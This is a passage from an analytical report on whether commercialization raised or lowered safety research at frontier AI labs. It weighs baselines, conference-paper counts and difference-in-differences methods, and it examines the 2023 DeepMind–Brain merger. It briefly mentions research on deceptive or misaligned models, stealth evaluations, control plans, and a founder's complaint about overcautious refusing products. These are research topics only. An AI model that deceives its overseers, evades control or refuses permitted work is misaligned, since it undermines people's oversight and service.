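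The direction of the error depends on how corporate money affected safety research. If any commercial influence reduces safety research, the baseline is already too low, and a comparison with it will understate the damage. If corporate money instead paid for work that donors would not have funded, the baseline is too high, and the comparison will understate the benefit.

### Whether a nonprofit could have kept up

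OpenAI says that a nonprofit would have fallen behind. Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019), and the company has since said that it estimated that year that it would need on the order of $10 billion. If he was right, the realistic alternative to today's OpenAI is a small laboratory that can't train the most capable models.

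The accounts support OpenAI's claim that its nonprofit was short of money, although OpenAI has an interest in making that claim because it helps to justify the company's restructuring and its defence against Musk. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment when OpenAI began, but he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* reports Altman's testimony that Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million. At the end of 2018 the nonprofit had net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at its rate of spending.

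These figures show that OpenAI couldn't have raised $10 billion from its existing donors, but they don't rule out other funders. Anthropic raised $704 million before it had a product, although its backers were investors who could hope it would eventually have one.

Falling behind also wouldn't have ended OpenAI's safety research. The human-preferences paper needed some contractors and simulated robots, and a lab can study debate or interpretability on models that others have released. OpenAI had even planned for falling behind. In its 2019 announcement, it repeated its charter's promise to merge with an organisation that shared its values, if necessary, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

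If OpenAI would have stayed small without commercializing, as the company argues, then commercialization probably raised the level of its safety research. Even if the nonprofit had kept spending $51.5 million a year and devoted all of it to safety, OpenAI could match that today with about 0.13% of its revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 rate. But the same scenario makes it more likely that safety's share fell, because a small laboratory with no salespeople and few chips could easily have kept a tenth of its staff on safety.

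### The researchers who founded Anthropic

According to Guo's *Anthropic*, a company profile for the research firm Contrary, Dario Amodei left his job as OpenAI's vice president of research in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him at Anthropic. They included his sister Daniela Amodei, who was vice president of safety and policy, and Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability. The group also included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, so subtracting all 15 from OpenAI's safety staff would overstate the loss.

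Whether such a departure reduces safety research depends on the unit. An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be.

| Safety researchers | Old company | New company | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Just after 12 people leave | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Two years later, after hiring | 22 | 25 | 47 |

The old company has lost 27% of its safety researchers, while the two companies together have gained 57%. The combined total is the better measure of how much safety research exists. The old company's figure still matters to anyone worried about that company's models, because a competitor's researchers can't inspect those models before release.

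The human-preferences paper had three OpenAI authors, all of whom had left the company by early 2021. Amodei and Brown went to Anthropic, and Paul Christiano started an alignment research nonprofit. Leike, one of the DeepMind authors, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. A count of OpenAI researchers alone would show a complete loss, a partial recovery and another loss, although at least four of the six authors were doing safety research somewhere for much of that time.

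Anthropic's founders had to hire staff, raise money and train their own models, and the company's first research papers came out about a year after Amodei left OpenAI. A count that includes both companies would therefore show a dip in 2021, even if everyone involved meant to do more safety research than before. In 2022, before Claude went on sale, Anthropic published work on training helpful and harmless assistants and on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles.

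It is harder to decide whether commercialization caused the split. Guo quotes Amodei's explanation that a group of colleagues believed in both making models larger and the need for alignment, trusted one another, and wanted to work together. Amodei doesn't mention money in that explanation. Guo also cites a report that the split followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

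The most specific link to commerce comes from the New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Before the Microsoft deal, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, headed by the promise to merge with another organisation. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, and he recalled thinking "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". He says Altman denied the provision existed until a colleague confirmed it, while Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei also wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", which suggests he might also have left a nonprofit run by Altman.

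The baseline depends on why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. If they left because of the Microsoft deal, they might have stayed without commercialization, and Anthropic might not exist. Anthropic's safety research would then count as a result of commercialization, minus whatever the same people would have done at OpenAI. If they left because they distrusted Altman, the baseline without commercialization should also include some version of Anthropic.

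### Other baselines

Researchers can also look beyond the laboratories' early years, though each alternative suits a different question.

| Baseline | Question it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's pre-2022 trend, projected forward | Did safety research grow faster or slower than it had been growing? | A few early years can support very different projections |
| Universities | How did safety research change where nobody had a model to sell? | Less computing power and little access to unreleased models |
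| Nonprofit institutes | How much safety research will donors pay for? | Most exist to study safety, so their share of it can't show what a general laboratory would choose |
| Companies without products | What do investors fund before there are customers? | Few examples, and investors usually expect a product eventually |

A projected baseline is better than a flat one, because safety research was already growing. Juric and colleagues searched three databases for papers published up to 2019 on subjects from privacy to value alignment, and found a marked increase from 2015. Their result can't be used as a growth rate for narrow-sense safety research at a frontier lab, because their search covered safety broadly and alignment was still a small subject.

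Projections of OpenAI's spending depend heavily on the assumed pattern of growth. Spending grew by about $20 million a year between 2016 and 2018, and at that pace it would have reached roughly $150 million in 2023. If it had instead kept growing by 80% a year, as it did in 2018, it would have reached about $970 million. The failed fundraising of 2018 suggests that even the lower projection was optimistic.

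Universities help us judge what scientists study when they don't have to sell anything. Strauss and colleagues found a slightly smaller share of safety papers at universities than at companies, which is some evidence against the idea that commerce always displaces safety research. But the laboratories fund some academic safety research, and universities study models that the companies built, so academic research isn't independent of commercialization.

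Nonprofit institutes come closer to OpenAI's original form, and their budgets could indicate how much money donors would have offered OpenAI. Their publication counts are less reliable. Juric and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. Its paper count would therefore be a misleading baseline, even though the institute has no trade secrets to protect.

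Anthropic may be the most informative example of a company without a product, from its founding in 2021 until it released Claude in March 2023. It had investors and capable models but no customers, which helps separate the effect of commercial pressure from the effect of having no models worth studying. But it was a small group of people who had left another company largely over safety, so a typical lab with the same money would probably have done less safety research. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in 2024 with the stated aim of selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, could have been a second example. However, it has published very little, and outsiders can't tell how much of its work is about safety.

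## Separating the effect of commercialization from the growth of the whole field

Safety research also grew quickly after 2022 at universities, which don't sell models, so a lab that published more of it in those years may have just grown with the field. To isolate the effect of commercialization, we have to subtract the growth that would have happened without it. This requires a measure of the whole field, and good ones now exist. It also requires a comparison group that commercialization didn't affect, which probably doesn't exist.

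### How fast the field grew

The best yearly series comes from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper from its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class is fairly close to the narrow sense of safety research. Its largest subjects are interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457).

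| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold between 2022 and 2025. Part of the rise came because the conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers on all subjects. Safety's share of those papers grew more than sixfold.

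The growth began well before ChatGPT. Juric and colleagues, whose search ended in 2019, found that interpretability was already driving much of the increase, and the conference count rose more than fivefold between 2019 and 2022. At that pace, the conference count would have reached 256 in 2025 instead of 744, so growth did accelerate. Submission deadlines make the change hard to date. ICLR 2023 papers were due in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so 2024 is the first year in which all authors had months to react to it.

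A broader definition gives slower growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory trained a program to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. It found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, and yearly output grew 312%, to about four times its starting level. These articles still made up only about 2% of AI research.

The conference series also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It contains only five papers on model organisms and nine on control, so it is a poor guide to newer subjects. Because the language model was given only titles and abstracts, some of the growth may come from researchers describing familiar kinds of work as safety research once the subject became popular.

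### Who wrote the new papers

Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Some papers may have authors from more than one of these laboratories, so together they contributed to at most about a tenth of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available. They led fewer. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as the lead organisation on 42 of its 107. These totals combine all years, so they can't show whether any laboratory's safety research grew as fast as the field's.

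The published results include a trend only for a wider group of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a link to this group. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) did. The group's output grew thirtyfold, but most of the field's growth came from papers with no link to the group.

The group includes many nonprofits, so the fall in its share doesn't measure the laboratories' decline. The 2019 share is also based on only nine papers, and reclassifying one would move it by 11 percentage points. Treating the nine as a random sample gives a plausible range of about 21% to 86%. All of that range is above the later share of 16%, so the share probably did fall, but the size of the fall is unknown. The compilers worked from a fixed list of organisations, and any new ones missing from it would exaggerate the fall.

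Safety research appears to have grown much more slowly in staff than in papers. Stephen McAleese estimated that the number of FTEs in technical safety research worldwide grew 21% a year, or about 1.8-fold in three years. His model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The estimated growth therefore comes only from new organisations, and 21% is probably too low. His separate totals of about 300 FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply 26% a year, though the later total includes organisations missing from the earlier one.

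A laboratory whose safety research grew sixfold in three years would have grown much faster than the field by McAleese's staff estimates, but much more slowly by the number of conference papers. A fair comparison has to measure the laboratory and the field in the same unit, such as staff or papers.

### Subtracting the field's growth

Suppose a laboratory published 10 safety papers at these conferences in 2022 and 60 in 2025. Its output grew sixfold, but its share of the field's safety papers fell from 21% to 8% because the field's total grew 15.5-fold.

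Frontier labs' share of safety research probably fell between 2023 and 2025. The combined output of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the Future of Life Institute's list grew 1.7-fold, while the number of safety papers at conferences grew 7.4-fold. The two sources define safety differently, and the institute's list mostly leaves out collaborations with outsiders. However, those collaborations would need to have grown a great deal to explain the roughly fourfold difference.

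Losing ground doesn't mean that commercialization held the laboratory back. To estimate its effect, economists would normally use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, illustrate the method with American states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and states that didn't. For a laboratory, the calculation has three steps:

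1. Subtract the laboratory's safety papers before commercialization from its safety papers afterwards.
2. Do the same for a comparison group, such as a university, over the same years.
3. Subtract the university's change from the laboratory's.

effect = (laboratory after − laboratory before) − (university after − university before)

The method uses the change in the university's paper count to estimate how the laboratory's count would have changed without commercialization. Because it compares changes rather than starting points, it still works if the laboratory starts with more papers than the university.

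Suppose the university published 2 safety papers in 2022 and 31 in 2025, the same 15.5-fold growth as the field. The answer then depends on whether the researcher compares the number of papers added or the proportional growth.

| | Papers added | Proportional growth |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, from 10 papers to 60 | 50 | 6-fold |
| University, from 2 papers to 31 | 29 | 15.5-fold |
| Papers expected from the laboratory in 2025 | 39 | 155 |
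| Estimated effect of commercialization | +21 | −95 |

The same four numbers can imply that commercialization added 21 papers or removed 95, depending on the functional form of the comparison. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that this choice can be ignored, in practice, only with something close to random assignment, outcomes that would have stayed stable without the change, or a mixture of the two. Nobody chose at random which organisations would sell chatbots, and safety research was growing everywhere, so researchers have to defend the form they use.

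Neither proportional growth nor the number of papers added is obviously the right basis for comparison. Proportional growth penalises laboratories that started early, because much of the field's increase came from people who were new to safety research. A laboratory that already had a safety team couldn't grow as a new entrant, so expecting 155 papers from it is probably unreasonable. Counting papers added favours large laboratories, which can add more papers than a small university group without giving safety any higher priority.

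### Whether laboratories and universities were on the same path

The central assumption of difference-in-differences is parallel trends, meaning that the laboratories and the universities would have changed by the same amount without commercialization. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Roth and colleagues give an example of how that check can mislead. Boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Because Jewish boys celebrate their bar mitzvahs at 13, a study could pass the check and still wrongly conclude that the ceremony makes boys taller.

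Safety research at laboratories and universities might have diverged after 2022 even without commercialization. A laboratory can study its new model before universities get access to it. Strauss and colleagues list the records that companies keep to themselves, including usage logs, reports of safety failures and the data used to adjust the models' behaviour. Universities therefore couldn't expand into some subjects as quickly as laboratories could.

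The method also assumes that laboratories don't change their behavior before the event. Companies usually prepare a product long before they launch it, and OpenAI's leaders were planning for investors in 2017. If a laboratory moved safety researchers onto a product a year before its release, the "before" count would already be low, and the comparison would understate the loss.

Another AI laboratory can be a worse comparison group than universities, which don't sell models. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020, so using it as the unaffected group for Anthropic in 2023 would compare one commercial laboratory with another. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden" because changes caused by the first company's commercialization distort the estimate for the second.

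### Effects that spread to universities

Universities are a poor comparison group because commercialization at the laboratories affected them too. ChatGPT gave academics a popular subject to study and drew many of them into safety research. If 15 of the hypothetical university's 29 extra papers came from that interest, the university would have added only 14 without ChatGPT. The estimated effect on the laboratory should then be 36 additional papers, not 21, because subtracting all 29 removes some of the growth that commercialization caused.

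Money and models from the laboratories have the same effect on the comparison. OpenAI's Superalignment grants paid for university research, and academics run many of their experiments on models that companies built and released. A safety paper that a professor writes with an OpenAI grant and an OpenAI model counts toward the university's total, which makes OpenAI look worse.

Hiring biases the estimate the other way. If a professor who writes three safety papers a year moves to a laboratory, the laboratory gains three papers a year and the university loses three, so the gap between them widens by six even though the total is unchanged. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, cite a count of 180 faculty members whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Strauss and colleagues point out that people also move back, which causes the opposite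 error.

Joint papers also make the groups harder to separate, though it is unclear how much. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities in generative AI as a whole. But in the conference data, Google DeepMind appears on 65 safety papers that it didn't lead, which suggests that its safety researchers often work with outsiders. Counting authorship fractionally would at least divide the credit for each joint paper among the groups that wrote it.

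### Other causes of growth after 2022

Four other developments could have increased safety research in the same years. Each distorts the comparison only if it affected laboratories and universities differently. A development that raised the laboratories' output more makes commercialization look more beneficial than it was, and one that raised the universities' output more does the reverse.

| Other cause | Where it probably raised safety research more | Error in the estimated effect |
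|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Laboratories | Too high |
| Philanthropy | Universities | Too low |
| Government institutes | Universities | Too low |
| Regulation | Laboratories | Too high |

Better models gave everyone more to study, but the labs had access to them first. Commercial money may have caused part of the field's growth.

Philanthropic money mostly went to people outside the companies. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, is credited in 120 of the conference safety papers, while the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder appears in 10. Open Philanthropy was supporting safety research well before 2022, so only the increase in its support could distort the comparison.

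Governments began to employ safety researchers in large numbers in 2023, when Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute. McAleese puts the institute's technical safety staff at 50 FTEs, more than at any of the three laboratories. The institute also raises universities' output by funding outside research, and it lowers the laboratories' output when it recruits their researchers. Its tests of unreleased models may prompt some extra research inside the companies, but overall it probably reduces the laboratories' share of safety research.

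Regulation applies mainly to the companies, and some of the testing they do to comply counts as research. Their exposure to regulation is partly a result of commercialization. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company can become subject to them by selling more. Research done to comply therefore belongs in an estimate of commercialization's total effect, but not in an estimate of the research companies would do voluntarily.

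The errors partly cancel, but nobody knows their sizes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Secrecy adds another error, because when labs publish less of their research, commercialization looks more harmful to the research itself than it was.

### A test that existing data could support

Researchers have used conference papers to study cause and effect in AI before. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see who gained from the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. They treated its success in a 2012 image-recognition contest as an event few people expected, and used conferences outside AI to estimate how AI conferences would have developed without that event.

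One study found that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than its estimate predicted. The 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more than predicted, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. The firms collaborated mainly with elite universities, so elite universities are the comparison group the laboratories have influenced most.

The 2026 conference data would support a similar study of safety research. The dataset is public, though it identifies organisations only for safety papers, so someone would have to add them for a sample of the other 53,000 or so. The study could work like this:

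1. Use only ICLR and ICML, which have results for 2026. Treat 2019 to 2022 as "before" and 2024 to 2026 as "after", and leave out 2023, when authors had different amounts of time to react to ChatGPT.
2. Combine OpenAI and Anthropic, so that the founders' move between them doesn't matter, and combine DeepMind with the rest of Google throughout.
3. Keep each researcher with their 2022 employer, so that a professor hired in 2024 still counts for the university. Place newcomers with their first employer.
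4. Remove university papers that had a laboratory's funding or a co-author from a laboratory.
5. Compare the laboratories separately with elite universities and with lower-ranked ones.
6. Count papers on other AI subjects as well as safety papers.

Comparing the laboratories with two groups of universities gives two estimates of the effect of commercialization. The true effect lies between them if the laboratories' growth without commercialization would have fallen between the growth of the two groups. This is a weaker assumption than supposing that the laboratories would have matched one group exactly.

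A laboratory's papers on other subjects help account for anything that changed its whole output, such as a general slowdown in publishing. *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026), an economics paper comparing how children affect women and men, discusses a method called a triple difference, which allows trends to diverge as long as they diverge equally in both groups. Here, the method would compare the growth of safety papers and other papers at the laboratories, then compare that difference with the difference at universities.

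| Invented growth | Safety papers | Other AI papers | Safety growth ÷ other growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 6-fold | 2-fold | 3 |
| Universities | 15.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.2 |

Safety research grew faster than other subjects both at the laboratories and in the rest of the field, but its lead was only about half as large at the laboratories. This comparison would be better evidence about priorities than the number of safety papers alone. It would still mislead if a laboratory withheld mainly capability papers from publication, as Anthropic says it does.

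Before running the study, its authors should write down what each result would mean.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Laboratories ahead of both university groups, in papers added and proportionally | Commercialization increased safety research |
| Laboratories behind both groups on both measures | Commercialization reduced published safety research, and perhaps the research itself |
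| Ahead in papers added but behind proportionally | Neither side, unless there is a good argument for one of the measures |
| Ahead of one university group and behind the other | Neither side, since the effect could be positive, negative or zero |

A finding that safety research grew faster at the laboratories than at universities would be somewhat more convincing than the opposite finding. General enthusiasm after ChatGPT would still raise the university figures after the study had removed joint and company-funded papers, so the laboratories would have outpaced the universities despite it. A critic who found that the laboratories lagged would have to rule out that enthusiasm and growing secrecy as explanations, while the laboratories would have to rule out regulation and early access to models if they came out ahead.

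Chance is a serious problem with so few laboratories. An event that affects only one of them, such as the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023, doesn't average out as it would across hundreds of companies. Roth and colleagues describe a simple check, which is to repeat the calculation for each university as if it were the one that had commercialized. With one laboratory and 19 universities, the laboratory would need the largest gap of all 20 to pass the usual 5% test.

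The study should also report how wrong the parallel trends assumption would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose the laboratories pulled ahead by nine papers a year, and the two groups had never diverged by more than three before 2022. Overturning the result would then require something other than commercialization to have pushed them apart by more than three times that much. This is quite possible after a change as large as the arrival of capable chatbots.

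There may be too few early papers for any of these checks to settle the question. The three conferences published 114 safety papers in total from 2019 to 2022. Over the whole period, the laboratories contributed at most a tenth of the safety papers. If they contributed a tenth in those first four years, they published about 11.

The data also end too early to test the effect of heavy commercialization. Authors submitted their papers for the 2026 conferences by early that year, before Anthropic earned most of its revenue to date. A study using these data would estimate what happened when the laboratories began selling AI models. The effect of selling tens of billions of dollars' worth could first appear in conference papers from 2027 and 2028.

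## The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain as a test

Universities and frontier labs may differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 seems to offer a simpler one. It put DeepMind, which had concentrated on long-term research, in charge of Google's main AI models, so we can ask what happened to DeepMind's safety research afterwards.

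### What Google merged

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the merger on 20 April 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the new unit would build more capable AI "more safely and responsibly" and speed up Google's progress. The lab's first big joint project was a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text, which Google later released as Gemini.

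Google merged the two labs in large part to move faster. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that the laboratory needed to work faster and make decisions more simply, and he added a vice president of product to his leadership team. In Bloomberg, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier.

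DeepMind entered the merger with two teams that worked on the safety of future AI. The Alignment team studied how a system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team looked for ways to make very capable systems do what people want, even when people can't easily judge the results.

Brain's safety research was more scattered. Three Brain researchers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper, but those two left years before the merger. Brain still had people working on robustness and interpretability. Google Research kept its responsible AI, privacy and security teams, so much of Google's safety research, broadly defined, stayed outside the merged laboratory.

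### One merger, several dates

The merger looks like a test because DeepMind's safety researchers kept the same parent company while their laboratory's role changed. If building Google's flagship product crowds out safety research, that research should shrink after April 2023.

The change was fairly gradual, though. Hassabis mentioned that Google's AI leaders had coordinated their work "over recent months", so some people may have changed projects before the announcement. Google also kept moving teams afterwards. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's Responsible AI teams and its remaining teams that built AI models would join Google DeepMind. That October, he announced in *The AI opportunity* that the team behind the Gemini app would join too. Google DeepMind therefore took charge of the public chatbot 18 months after it took charge of the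 models.

In 2026, Google decided to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people into the organisation that handles its lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

| Date | Who moved | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google Brain | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams and remaining model-building teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
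| October 2024 | Gemini app team | The division that includes search | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | About 90 people working on AI responsibility | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

A researcher could choose any of the first three dates as the start of DeepMind's commercial period. The choice matters most when safety research is defined broadly, because the Responsible AI teams joined DeepMind between the merger and the transfer of the app.

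### Signs of growth

The best evidence that safety research grew after the merger is the growth of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, which developed from two earlier DeepMind teams and works on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. The team reported that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% between January and August 2024, which made it about 1.9 times its original size after 20 months. In August 2024 it put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted, which implies 16 to 26 at the start of 2023.

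Both rates are higher than the 21% to 26% a year that McAleese's estimates imply for technical safety staff worldwide, although his estimates are probably too low. Some of the growth in 2023 may have come from Brain researchers who transferred to the team. The 2024 figure is better evidence, because all of that growth came after the merger.

It is harder to tell whether the merger made the team grow faster, because DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016 but hasn't published its early size. Suppose the team had 20 people at the start of 2023. If it had started with four people seven years earlier, it had been growing by about 26% a year, so the merger year's 39% was an acceleration. If it had started with two, it had already been growing by about 39% a year, and the rate didn't change in the merger year.

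The team's later size is also unknown. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) covers two years of its research but gives no staff figure. The podcaster Rob Wiblin wrote in his notes on an interview with Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Google also created a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation in February 2024 and put Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, in charge. She told TechCrunch that its work would help models understand human preferences, recognise what they don't know and resist attacks. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported that Google formed it partly by combining existing teams, so its creation alone is weak evidence of growth. By August 2024 it contained the AGI safety team, a team that trained current Gemini models to behave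 safely, and a group studying how to align AI with people who disagree about values.

Google published the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from its models, in May 2024. It lists abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards, and describes how Google would test for them and respond. The first version contained no firm commitments. The safety team defended this by saying the science was still at an early stage. Version 2 spelled out the safeguards Google would expect at each level of danger and added a section on misaligned models, which Shah and Farquhar say no other company's framework had at the time. Version 3 added harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 added lower levels for less severe risks.

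The number of versions doesn't measure research, because a company can revise a policy without running experiments. But Google needed new research to apply this policy. To assess Gemini 3 Pro, for example, it used the team's tests of whether a model can act stealthily and understand its own situation. Shah and Farquhar also report that their team once did most of the work, which now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". This would be a large expansion of safety work, though much of it is probably engineering and risk management.

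In 2025 the team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper on how it plans to prevent misuse and misalignment. It later added a separate plan for controlling models that might not behave as intended. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on that subject from any of the three laboratories up to July 2024. Each plan adds at most one to a count of papers, even if it directs the work of dozens of people.

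Paper counts miss even more of the team's work with outsiders. Shah and Farquhar say the team advised on more than 70 pieces of external research in two years. The Future of Life Institute's list, which mostly leaves out such collaborations, contains only 27 Google DeepMind papers from January 2024 to May 2026. Advising takes some of the team's time, but outside researchers do most of the work, so counting each piece in full would overstate DeepMind's own output.

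### Closer to Gemini

The team's work has become more product-focused since the merger. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid Gemini's current priorities, because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now works closely with the Gemini teams and puts more emphasis on getting its methods used.

Its interpretability research shows the difference. In 2024 the researchers concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. The results on practical problems were mostly disappointing, and the researchers moved most of their effort to other methods. These included probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The team helped Google build probes into Gemini to catch misuse.

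Shah and Farquhar say the safety team works more on Gemini because today's models now resemble the systems they worry about, so progress on Gemini is likely to carry over. They also want to be ready in case a Gemini model soon starts to drive AI research. A critic could say instead that the product's needs now determine what the team studies. Both explanations would account for more work on Gemini, but only the critic's implies that research with no use for the product will disappear. That hasn't happened so far, as the team still publishes mathematical work on debate between AI systems and on what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals.

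The move also affects how much of the team's work outsiders see. Most of its work on safeguards is unpublished, as are its recent experiments on debate. Adapting a known method to a working product takes much effort and often produces nothing new enough to publish. DeepMind's count of safety papers could therefore have fallen between 2023 and 2025 even if its safety team was doing more work than before.

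### Signs of pressure

Many staff accounts describe commercial pressure, but few deal specifically with safety research. In May 2025, CNBC spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the companies they described. They said that tighter deadlines and a preference for new products had reduced research and safety checks, according to CNBC's report, which NBC Los Angeles republished. Most of the detail concerns Meta. For Google, the report cites the absorption of Brain into DeepMind as a sign that the company had given research a lower priority, but the merger is the event being tested, so it can't also be evidence of its own effect.

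*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* adds that safety researchers its author knows at DeepMind find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This second-hand account conflicts with what the AGI safety team told job applicants in early 2025, which was that none of its projects were held back by a lack of compute and that it mainly needed more people. The team had a reason to make itself sound attractive to applicants. Conditions may also have worsened in the year between the two accounts, or the accounts may describe different teams.

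Pressure from the top is easier to document. In February 2025 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, sent a memo urging AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products". He seems to have been objecting to products that refuse too many requests or lecture their users. Removing an overcautious filter would reduce safeguards in the broad sense, but it wouldn't necessarily take anyone away from research on deceptive models. Although the memo is good evidence of what a powerful founder wanted from Google's products, it does little to show that Google cut safety research in the narrow sense.

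Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's limits and dangers. Google answered critics by saying that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one later that month.

If Google's reply is accurate, it ran the tests on time and was late only in publishing the model card. But the public was already using the "experimental" model, and until the card appeared, they had to rely on Google's word about the tests. In this case, Google's commercial schedule moved faster than its disclosure, but we can't tell from that whether it did less safety research than it would have done with a later release.

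In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has worked with him since DeepMind's early days, took over. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he had "total confidence" in Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders. Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, left the same month with several colleagues to start a company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) presented the changes in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

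Three DeepMind engineers who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2026) were less positive. They said power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the rest of the company was gradually absorbing the laboratory. One called the change in leadership a "small step" in a longer trend. If they are right, the 2023 merger was an early stage of a process that was still under way in 2026.

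The transfer of the 90-person responsibility team bears more directly on safety. The team's specialists assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. DIGITIMES reports worries inside Google that the team will lose independence and become less able to spot dangers in new models. The worry is about what the team will be free to conclude, since the transfer doesn't cut any of the 90 jobs. OpenAI's economic researchers, whose head also reported to a global affairs chief, had made a similar complaint.

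On 30 September 2026, a few weeks after the transfer, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and at first restricted access to it. Limiting who can first use a powerful model gives a company time to find problems but reduces early sales. It can also help ration scarce chips. Google could have made this release decision with a large or small safety research team.

### A break in the records

Publication counts could in principle show whether growth or pressure had the greater effect, but the merger changed what "DeepMind" refers to in most of them. Strauss and colleagues avoid this problem by combining Google and DeepMind throughout, but an increase in publications by other Google researchers could then hide a decline at DeepMind.

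Delaney and colleagues cover about 15 months before the merger and 16 months after it. They count Brain only from April 2023, so the second period includes more researchers, which weakens a before-and-after comparison. The DeepMind index behind *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* and the Future of Life Institute's list both start in 2023, so they cover at most a few months before the merger.

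A hypothetical laboratory shows how large the distortion can be. Its researchers write the same papers every year, and only the organisation chart changes. The count uses the broad sense of safety.

| Invented laboratory | Safety papers a year | All papers a year | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind alone | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After Brain joins, with 6 safety papers out of 200 | 16 | 300 | 5.3% |
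| After Responsible AI joins, with 30 out of 40 | 46 | 340 | 13.5% |
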